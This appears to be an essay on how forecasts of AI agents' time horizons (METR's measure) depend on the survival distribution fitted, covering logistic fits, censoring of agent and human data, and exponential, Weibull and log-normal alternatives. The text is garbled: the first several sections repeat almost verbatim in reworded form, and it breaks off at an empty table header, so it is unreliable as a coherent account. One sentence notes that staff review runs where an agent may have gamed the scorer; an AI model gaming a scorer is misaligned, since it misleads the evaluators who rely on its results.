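# How sensitive AI time-horizon forecasts are to the choice of survival distribution

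## What a time horizon measures and why the data are censored

A time horizon measures what an AI agent can do by how long the same work takes a person. An agent here is a language model running inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons by model release date shows exponential growth since 2019, and forecasters extend that trend to estimate when AI will be able to do weeks or months of human work.

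METR estimates an agent's time horizon by giving it a couple of hundred tasks, fitting a curve to its passes and failures, and reading the horizon off the curve. A METR employee, commenting on the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, called the curve "just one of many functions" that fit the results reasonably, and added that the exponential trend appears with other curves too. That is reassuring about the middle of the curve, where most of the tasks are. But forecasts often depend on the ends, such as how short a task must be before an agent almost never fails it, or how often an agent succeeds at tasks longer than any in the test. The curves differ there, and the test results provide little evidence about which is right. Doctors, actuaries and engineers have long faced this problem, since they too estimate how long things last from records that stop early. They call such curves survival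 distributions.

### From tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from HCAST, take between one minute and 30 hours. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-card code that makes a financial testing tool thirty times faster. In January 2026 METR replaced this suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis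 by two Berkeley statisticians.

To measure how long each task takes a human, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete timed attempts, typically about four per task. The task's human time, written t from here on, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks in the 1.1 suite, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the release note for the suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time.

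These professionals also start without knowing the project, as a freelancer or new hire would. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. So a "two-hour task" in this literature may take someone who knows the project much less than two hours.

The agent then attempts each task several times, eight in the 2025 paper and six in METR's more recent practice. A program scores each run. If the score is continuous, METR converts it to pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. For the RE-Bench problems, the threshold is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Staff also review runs in which the agent may have gamed the scorer, and correct the result if it did.

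For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, the standard curve for yes-or-no outcomes, to the passes and failures, with the logarithm of human time as the explanatory variable. Kwa and colleagues write the probability of success on a task of human time t as

p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the agent's success curve, which has two parameters. The first is the 50% time horizon h, the human time at which p(t) equals one half, because log h − log t is zero there and σ(0) is 0.5. The second is the slope β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so that many variants of one problem do not dominate the fit.

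Any other horizon follows from the same two numbers. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the human time at which an agent succeeds with probability p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for p = 0.8 comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Put those ratios into the formula and β lies between about 0.77 and 1. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so a fivefold gap would place its 80% horizon at 22 minutes.

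The 80% figure should not be treated as a second, separate measurement, because the curve has too few parameters. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, pointed out in a January 2026 METR note that getting better at tasks near its 20% horizon can lower an agent's 80% horizon. Success on the hard tasks flattens the fitted curve, which lowers it at the easy end even if the agent's performance on easy tasks stays the same.

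METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the day its developer announced it and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, the calendar time the frontier horizon takes to double. In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, and the doubling time was 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). On the 1.1 suite, the long-run doubling time is 196 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than the horizon of any one model because, if the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high together and the slope hardly changes. They extended the line and expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

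The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work, although people often take them to be how long an agent can work by itself. METR corrects this misunderstanding in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the current estimates. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, and running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon. Completing many short tasks does not show a long horizon either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since they could be divided among a thousand people. The long tasks in METR's suite are meant to be indivisible, like debugging a complex system where each fix exposes the next fault.

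A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent passes half of the tasks every time, or that it passes every task half of the time. METR's results lie in between. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the "probability" in a success curve therefore reflects differences among tasks of the same length, and the rest reflects chance variation between attempts at the same task.

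### Task length in the place of time

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last. Suppose someone switches on 100 light bulbs at once. After one month 80 still burn, after two months 50, and after three months 40. The survival curve, S(t), is the share that has not failed by time t, so S(1) = 0.8, S(2) = 0.5 and S(3) = 0.4.

The hazard is the rate of failure at a given point among the bulbs that have lasted until then. In the first month 20 of the 100 bulbs fail, a hazard of 20%. In the second month 30 of the remaining 80 fail, or 37.5%. In the third month 10 of the remaining 50 fail, which is 20% again. Half as many bulbs fail as in the first month, but half as many are left, so the risk to each is the same.

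A quantile is the time at which the survival curve falls to a given share. Half of the bulbs last at least two months, so the median is two months. Eighty percent last at least one month, so the quantile for a share of 80% is one month.

For agents, human time replaces the months used for the bulbs. S(t) becomes the probability that the agent completes a task that takes a human time t, which is the agent's success curve. The 50% horizon is the median of that curve, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) is 80%. Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition is equivalent. They define the success curve as the average success rate over tasks of length t drawn from some population, assume that it falls steadily as t grows, and define the horizon at any level q as the task length at which the curve equals q.

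METR's formula then turns out to be a well-known survival distribution. The logistic fit assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as log t rises:

log[S(t)/(1 − S(t))] = β(log h − log t).

Taking the exponential of both sides gives S(t)/(1 − S(t)) = (h/t)^β, and solving for S(t) gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the survival curve of the log-logistic distribution, with median h and shape β. The distribution is so named because the logarithm of the failure time follows a logistic distribution. METR's formula for horizons at other levels is the textbook formula for a log-logistic quantile. METR took its approach from psychometrics, where item response theory uses logistic curves to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of test questions, and so it adopted a survival distribution without intending to.

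The analogy between task length and a light bulb's lifetime has a weak point. A bulb in its third month is the same bulb that survived the first two, but a ten-hour task in METR's suite is a different task from any of the one-hour tasks, and a failed run does not record how many hours of human work the agent had completed before it went wrong. The "hazard at five hours" therefore compares the success rate on five-hour tasks with the rate on slightly longer ones. If longer tasks also tend to be of a more difficult kind, that will look exactly like a hazard. The curves can be fitted without settling this question, but the case for preferring one curve to another partly depends on it.

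### How the data are censored

An observation is censored when it shows only that an event happened before or after some point, not exactly when. For example, if a patient is still alive when a trial ends, their survival time is longer than the trial by an unknown amount. Time-horizon data are censored in the agents' results, at the upper limit of the task suite, and in the human times.

Every agent result is censored. Suppose that on a given run an agent has a breaking point, a task length beyond which it would fail. If it passes a six-hour task, we learn only that its breaking point is above six hours, and if it fails, only that it is below. Data like these, with one yes-or-no observation per subject, are called current status data. A health survey that visits each infant once and records whether the mother has weaned it yet collects the same kind of information about the age of weaning.

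The standard way to fit a survival curve to such data is to choose the curve that maximizes the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of results under that curve. Each pass on a task of length t contributes a factor S(t) to the likelihood, and each failure contributes 1 − S(t). If S(t) is log-logistic, this is the same calculation as a logistic regression on log t, so METR's procedure already handles this form of censoring correctly, apart from the family weights and a stray penalty term that METR found in its code and removed in March 2026.

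An exact failure time helps determine the shape of the whole survival curve. A censored observation, such as a pass or failure at six hours, only helps determine the curve's height at six hours, unless the analyst assumes a shape that links that point to the rest of the curve. Repeated runs on the same task add less information than one might expect from their number, because GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon.

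These problems are most severe in the short-task tail, where tasks are far shorter than h and success is nearly certain. Kwa estimates that distinguishing a 99% success rate from a 98% one by counting passes requires around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. Keeping faulty tasks that rare may be harder than collecting enough tasks. If 2% of tasks are faulty, no agent can score above 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. METR therefore publishes no 99% horizon, though it expects the true one would follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%.

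At the other end, the suite lacks very long tasks. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* counts roughly 230 tasks, from one second to over 20 hours, and none above 30 hours. This resembles a clinical trial that ends with many patients still alive. The limit hardly mattered for the models of 2024, whose success rates fell to nearly zero well before 30 hours, so the suite captured their whole decline. It matters a lot for an agent with a horizon of 12 hours. On a log-logistic curve with β at 0.86, the value that matches a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, such an agent still succeeds on about 31% of 30-hour tasks. The suite has no data on how quickly that success rate falls as tasks lengthen to 60 or 200 hours, in the long-task tail (the part of the curve far above h), so a forecaster's estimate there comes from the formula.

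The published confidence intervals give some idea of how thin the evidence was already getting below 30 hours. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally because the benchmark had few very long tasks, many of those had guessed human times, and the newest models had nearly exhausted it. The intervals also assume the log-logistic shape. METR computes them by resampling families, tasks and runs and refitting the same curve each time, so they leave out uncertainty about the curve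 itself.

The human times are censored too, and METR discards the censored observations when it estimates task lengths. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, of which 286 succeeded and 272, nearly half, did not. Only 13 of 249 attempts failed on the tasks that take a few seconds, so almost all the discarded attempts were on longer tasks.

A failed attempt carries information about how long a task takes. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR's rule uses only the two successful times, whose geometric mean is about 2 hours 50 minutes. But the third person evidently needed more than eight hours. Even if we count that attempt as a success at eight hours, the geometric mean of the three times is four hours, so the estimate should be higher than that. Leaving out failures therefore makes tasks look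 shorter than they are. It also makes time horizons look shorter, because the agents' passes and failures are matched to task lengths that are too low.

Kwa accepts the direction of this effect. The January note's defence is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. I think this defence is weak as it stands, because survival analysis handles this case best. When people stop for unrelated reasons, the time they spent is a valid lower bound on the time they would have needed to finish.

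## What a time horizon measures and why the data are censored

A time horizon measures what an AI agent can do, expressed as a length of human work. An agent is a language model running inside software that lets it use tools and take many steps in a row. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of time horizons by model release date shows exponential growth since 2019, and forecasters extend that trend to estimate when AI will be able to do weeks or months of human work.

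METR estimates an agent's time horizon by giving it a couple of hundred tasks, recording which ones it passes and fails, fitting a curve to the results and reading the horizon off the curve. A METR employee, commenting on the forum post *How to game the METR plot*, called the curve "just one of many functions" that fit the results reasonably, and added that the exponential trend appears with other curves too. That is reassuring about the middle of the curve, where most of the tasks are. But forecasts often depend on the ends, which describe how short a task must be before an agent almost never fails it and how often an agent succeeds at tasks longer than any in the test. The curves disagree there, and the test results provide little evidence about which is right. Doctors, actuaries and engineers have long faced the same problem, because they also estimate how long things last from records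 that stop early. They call these curves survival distributions.

### From tasks to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, mostly from a collection called HCAST, take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-card code that makes a financial testing tool thirty times faster. In January 2026 METR introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks, according to *On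 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's results.

To measure how long each task takes, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to make timed attempts, typically about four per task. The task's human time, written t from here on, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks in the 1.1 suite, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the release note for the suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have a measured human time.

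These professionals also start without knowing the project, as a freelancer or a new hire would. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. So a "two-hour task" in this literature may take someone who knows the project much less than two hours.

The agent then attempts every task several times (eight in the 2025 paper, six in METR's more recent practice), and a program scores each run. If the score is continuous, METR converts it to pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. On the RE-Bench problems, that threshold is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Staff also review runs in which the agent may have gamed the scorer, and correct the result if it did.

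For each agent METR fits a logistic curve, the standard curve for yes-or-no outcomes, to the passes and failures, with the logarithm of human time as the explanatory variable. Kwa and colleagues write the probability of success on a task of human time t as

p(t) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

This is the agent's success curve, and it has two parameters, h and β. The first, h, is the 50% time horizon, meaning the human time at which p(t) is 0.5. When t = h, log h − log t is zero, and σ(0) = 0.5. The slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In the fit, METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size so that many variants of one problem do not dominate the result.

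Any other horizon follows from the same two numbers. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the human time at which an agent succeeds with probability p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

which for p = 0.8 comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Put those ratios into the formula and β lies between about 0.77 and 1. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, so a fivefold gap would place its 80% horizon at 22 minutes.

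The fitted curve has too few parameters for the 80% figure to be a second, separate measurement. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, pointed out in a January 2026 METR note that an agent's 80% horizon can fall because the agent got better at tasks near its 20% horizon. Success on these hard tasks flattens the curve, which can lower it at the easy end even if the agent's performance on easy tasks stays the same.

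METR uses release dates only in the last step, when it plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the date its developer announced it and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, the calendar time in which the frontier horizon doubles. In the 2025 paper, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, and the doubling time was 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). On the 1.1 suite, the long-run doubling time is 196 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any one model's horizon because, if the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too high together and the slope hardly changes. They extended the line and forecast that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

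The hours in a time horizon are hours of human work, though people often take them to be how long an agent can work by itself. METR corrects this misreading in the first question of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries its running estimates. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes, and running all night does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon. Completing many small jobs does not show a long horizon either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since anyone could hand them out to a thousand people. It wants a long task to be work that nobody can split up, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes the next fault.

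A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could mean that an agent always passes half of them, or that it passes each one half the time. METR's results are a mix of the two. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the "probability" in a success curve therefore comes from differences among tasks of the same length, and the rest comes from chance variation between attempts at the same task.

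### Task length in the place of time

Survival analysis is the statistics of how long things last. Suppose someone switches on 100 light bulbs at once. After one month 80 still work, after two months 50, and after three months 40. The survival curve, S(t), is the share that has not failed by time t, so S(1) = 0.8, S(2) = 0.5 and S(3) = 0.4.

The hazard is the rate of failing at a given point among the bulbs that have lasted until then. In the first month, 20 of the 100 bulbs fail, a hazard of 20%. In the second month, 30 of the remaining 80 fail, a hazard of 37.5%. In the third month, 10 of the remaining 50 fail. The hazard is 20% again, as in the first month, because half as many bulbs fail out of half as many left.

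To find a quantile, we start with a share and read the matching time off the survival curve. Half of the bulbs last at least two months, so the median is two months, and eighty percent last at least one month.

For agents, the time that a task takes a human replaces the bulbs' months. S(t) becomes the probability that the agent completes a task of human time t, which is its success curve. The 50% horizon is the median of that curve, and the 80% horizon is the task length at which S(t) is 80%. Nguyen and Fithian's formal definition is equivalent. They define the success curve as the average success rate over tasks of length t drawn from some population, assume that it falls steadily as t grows, and define the horizon at any level q as the inverse of the curve at q.

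METR's formula then turns out to be a well-known survival distribution. The logistic fit assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as log t rises:

log[S(t)/(1 − S(t))] = β(log h − log t).

Taking the exponential of both sides gives S(t)/(1 − S(t)) = (h/t)^β, and solving for S(t) gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the survival curve of the log-logistic distribution, with median h and shape β. The distribution gets its name because the logarithm of the failure time follows a logistic distribution. METR's formula for horizons at other levels is the textbook formula for a log-logistic quantile. METR arrived at this distribution through psychometrics, where item response theory uses logistic curves to relate a person's ability to the difficulty of test questions.

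The light bulb analogy is imperfect because a bulb in its third month is the same bulb that survived the first two, whereas a ten-hour task in METR's suite is a different task from any of the one-hour tasks. A "fail" on the ten-hour task also doesn't show how many hours' worth of human work the agent completed before failing. The "hazard at five hours" therefore compares the success rate on five-hour tasks with the rate on slightly longer ones. If longer tasks also tend to be of a more difficult kind, the resulting drop in success will look exactly like a hazard. A curve can be fitted without settling this question, but the case for preferring one curve to another partly depends on it.

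### How the data are censored

Statisticians call an observation censored when it shows only that an event came before or after some point. For example, if a patient is alive when a trial ends, we know only that the survival time is longer than the trial. With time horizons, censoring affects the agents' results, the upper end of the task suite and the human times.

Every one of the agents' results is censored. Suppose an agent has a breaking point on a given run, a task length beyond which it would fail. If it passes a six-hour task, the breaking point is above six hours, and if it fails, the breaking point is below six hours, but neither result gives its exact value. Data with a single yes-or-no observation of each subject are called current status data. A health survey that visits each infant once and records whether it has been weaned collects the same kind of data about the age of weaning.

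A standard way to fit a survival curve to such data is to choose the curve with the highest likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed results under that curve. Each pass on a task of length t contributes a factor of S(t) to the likelihood, and each failure contributes 1 − S(t). If S(t) is log-logistic, this is the same calculation as a logistic regression on log t, so METR's procedure already handles this form of censoring correctly, except for the effects of its family weights and of a stray penalty term that METR removed from its code in March 2026.

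Censored data give less information than exact failure times. An exact failure time helps estimate the shape of the whole survival curve, but a pass or failure on a six-hour task helps estimate only the curve's height at six hours, unless the analyst assumes a shape that links that point to the rest of the curve. Repeated runs on the same task add less information than their number suggests, because GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon.

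These problems are worst for tasks far shorter than h, where success is near certain. Kwa estimates that telling a 99% success rate from a 98% one by counting passes would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. The limit on faulty tasks may be the harder condition to meet. If 2% of tasks are faulty, agents can score at most 98%, and the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. METR therefore publishes no 99% horizon, though it expects the true one would follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%.

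*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* counts roughly 230 tasks in the suite, ranging from one second to over 20 hours, with none above 30 hours. This resembles a clinical trial that ends with many patients still alive. The limit hardly mattered for the models of 2024, because their success rates had fallen close to zero well before 30 hours. It matters a lot for an agent with a horizon of 12 hours. On a log-logistic curve with β at 0.86, the value that matches a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, such an agent still succeeds on about 31% of 30-hour tasks. The suite has no results showing how quickly that rate falls as tasks lengthen to 60 or 200 hours, so a forecaster's estimates for this long-task tail, the part of the curve far above h, come from the formula.

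The published confidence intervals indicate how thin the evidence was already getting below 30 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and 66 hours is more than twice the length of the longest task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, declined to take the 12 hours literally because there were few very long tasks, people had often guessed how long those tasks take humans, and the newest models had nearly exhausted the benchmark. METR computes the intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and runs and refitting the same log-logistic curve each time, so they leave out any uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

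METR discards the censored human times when it estimates task lengths. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and discarded the 272 that failed, nearly half. Only 13 of 249 attempts failed on the tasks that take a few seconds, so almost all the discarded attempts were on longer tasks.

A failed attempt carries information about how long a task takes. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR's rule takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is about 2 hours 50 minutes. But the third person evidently needed more than eight hours. Even if that person had succeeded at eight hours, the geometric mean of the three times would be four hours, so the true figure is higher than that. Leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are. It also makes time horizons look shorter, because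 the lengths of the tasks that agents complete are understated.

Kwa accepts the direction of this effect. The defence in the January note is that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. That defence is weak as it stands, because survival analysis works best when people stop for unrelated reasons. The time they spent is then a valid lower bound on the time they needed. A better argument is that human time is supposed to be the time a skilled person needs, and some of those who failed may have lacked a skill the task required and would never have finished. Counting them would make the task look longer for the wrong reason. The right correction is therefore probably between nothing and the full amount.

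*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that fully accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, as expected if the correction multiplies all horizons by a similar factor, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. A bias that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that such a bias could arise if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, but could not test this without data that METR has not released.

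### Where measurement stands in late 2026

Within weeks of the 1.1 suite's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the suite nearly saturated and said that the method needed longer tasks. On May 8 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the notice: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." Sixteen hours is about half the length of the longest task. This is a sensible threshold because estimating a median requires a fair number of tasks both shorter and longer than it. In August the page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

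For some newer models, METR has relied on other evidence. In its November summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic.

On November 20, METR published results from a new task suite in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons have kept growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of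 Human Work*, cites the news site The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

A working week is about 40 hours, which is longer than the longest tasks in the 1.1 suite, so the new tasks extend the range of the data. It is unclear how long that range will exceed the agents' horizons. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from 40 hours to the 167 hours of a working month in about seven and a half months. To measure a horizon that long, METR would need many tasks longer than a working month, with measured or estimated human completion times.

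## The candidate curves and what each implies far from the middle

The formula for an agent's success curve affects both how short a task must be for the agent to complete it 99 times out of 100 and how often the agent will complete a task that takes a person a month. The example here is an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours, a little below METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The newest agents have horizons about ten times longer, but the usual formulas depend on task length t only through its ratio to the horizon, t/h, so the results for a 4-hour agent also hold for a 40-hour agent if every task length is multiplied by ten.

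### A chain of steps and the exponential curve

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant hazard fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve does, with one parameter instead of two. It gives the exponential curve,

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Success halves with every additional h of task length, as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's together. The hazard is ln 2/h, which is 0.17 per hour for the 4-hour agent, so a run that is still on track has a 16% chance of going wrong in the next hour of human work. Solving S(t) = p for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

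t = h × log₂(1/p).

For p = 0.8 this is 0.32h, or 77 minutes.

The curve follows from treating a task as a chain of steps. Suppose that a task has N steps, that the agent completes each one with probability a regardless of how the others went, and that one failed step ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then a × a × … × a, or a^N. If each step takes a person d minutes, a task of length t has t/d steps, so

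S(t) = a^(t/d).

By definition S(h) = 1/2, so a = 2^(−d/h). Substituting this into the formula gives S(t) = 2^(−t/h), which doesn't depend on the step length d. For example, if h is 4 hours, we can divide a 4-hour task into 48 five-minute steps, each with a 98.6% chance of success, or 24 ten-minute steps, each with a 97.2% chance, and get the same curve. As Ord points out, it makes no difference whether we count an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. Only the exponential has this property, because it requires S(x + y) = S(x) × S(y) for all lengths x and y.

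*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same reasoning to show that an agent with per-step accuracy a can complete ln(s)/ln(a) steps in a row before its success rate falls to s. Success falls to one half after 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after 693 at 99.9%, so small gains in accuracy make much longer chains possible. The same arithmetic gives the exponential's 99% horizon. Since 69 steps at 99% each bring success down to 50%, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of h, or three and a half minutes for the 4-hour agent.

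The assumptions behind the chain are strong, and Sinha and colleagues adopt them only for illustration. They note that real models do not keep a constant accuracy per step and sometimes correct their own mistakes. The chain also assumes that every step must succeed, which is not true of much real work. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of up to 20 linked operations on software services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed the individual segments 94.9% of the time on average, so multiplying would give about 35% for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7%. This is partly because the benchmark grades a chain on its final result and on the earlier checks that later segments depend on, so an agent can make mistakes in some intermediate steps and still pass.

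### Letting the hazard change

The Weibull curve adds one parameter, the shape k:

S(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/h)^k), which is the same as 2^(−(t/h)^k).

Its hazard is (k ln 2/h) × (t/h)^(k−1), and its horizon at success rate p is

t = h × (log₂(1/p))^(1/k).

When k = 1, all three formulas reduce to the exponential's. The hazard rises with task length when k is above 1, as it would if small errors accumulated until one caused the agent to fail, and falls when k is below 1, as it would if most failures came from misunderstanding the task at the start. If k is 0.6, which is close to the values people have fitted to real agents, the 4-hour agent's hazard is 0.18 per hour at one hour, 0.10 at four hours and 0.04 at forty.

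In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord stopped treating a constant hazard as the likely truth after seeing Weibull fits to METR's data. He also noted that, for a fixed 50% horizon, a lower k is neither better nor worse overall. Lowering k increases (t/h)^k for tasks shorter than h, which reduces success, and decreases it for tasks longer than h, which raises success. Two Weibull curves with the same h and different k therefore cross only at h, and the one that is better on long tasks is worse on short ones.

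With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 36 minutes, less than half the 77 minutes under the exponential. The 99% horizon is 12 seconds, or 1/1,160 of h.

### METR's log-logistic curve

METR's curve, as derived earlier, is

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), with horizons t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

The log-logistic curve's hazard is (β/t) × (1 − S(t)). If β is above 1, the hazard rises and then falls, and if β is 1 or less, it falls throughout. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how to distinguish the two cases using published horizons. β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. On very long tasks S(t) is close to zero, so the hazard is close to β/t and falls in inverse proportion to task length, which gives the curve its long tail.

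*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post replying to Ord, gives a rationale for this formula that doesn't require the agent to survive a task step by step. It treats an attempt at a task as a game between two players. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, a player of strength A beats one of strength B with probability A/(A + B). If the agent's strength is its horizon h and the task's strength is its length t, the agent wins with probability h/(h + t), which is the log-logistic curve with β = 1. An agent with a 4-hour horizon then completes 4/(4 + 16), or 20%, of 16-hour tasks. Raising both strengths to the power β gives the general formula.

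The same curve can also come from constant hazards, if some tasks are more dangerous per hour than others. Suppose each task has its own constant hazard λ, and that these hazards themselves follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Success on a single task of length t is e^(−λt). Averaging over tasks gives

∫ e^(−λt) · h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t),

with the integral running from zero to infinity, and this is again the log-logistic with β = 1. Zhao shows that some mixture of constant hazards reproduces the curve for every β up to 1, and that none does for β above 1. So a falling hazard in the fitted curve does not show that agents become safer as they progress through a task. It can also appear because the dangerous tasks have mostly dropped out of the successes by the time we look at long ones.

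To compare the Weibull and log-logistic curves fairly, we can make them agree at two points. Both already have a 50% horizon of 4 hours. To give the log-logistic the Weibull's 80% horizon of 36 minutes, we set β = ln 4/ln(6.61), or about 0.73, where 6.61 is the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon.

### The same middle with different ends

A fourth curve, the log-normal, replaces the logistic function with the cumulative bell curve Φ:

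S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/h)/σ), with horizons t = h × exp(−σz),

where z is the point at which Φ(z) = p. Its hazard always rises at first and then falls. Setting σ to 2.24 puts it through the same two points. The exponential has no second parameter to adjust, so it shares only the 4 hours.

| For an agent with h = 4 hours | Exponential | Weibull (k = 0.6) | Log-logistic (β ≈ 0.73) | Log-normal (σ ≈ 2.24) |
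|---|---|---|---|---|
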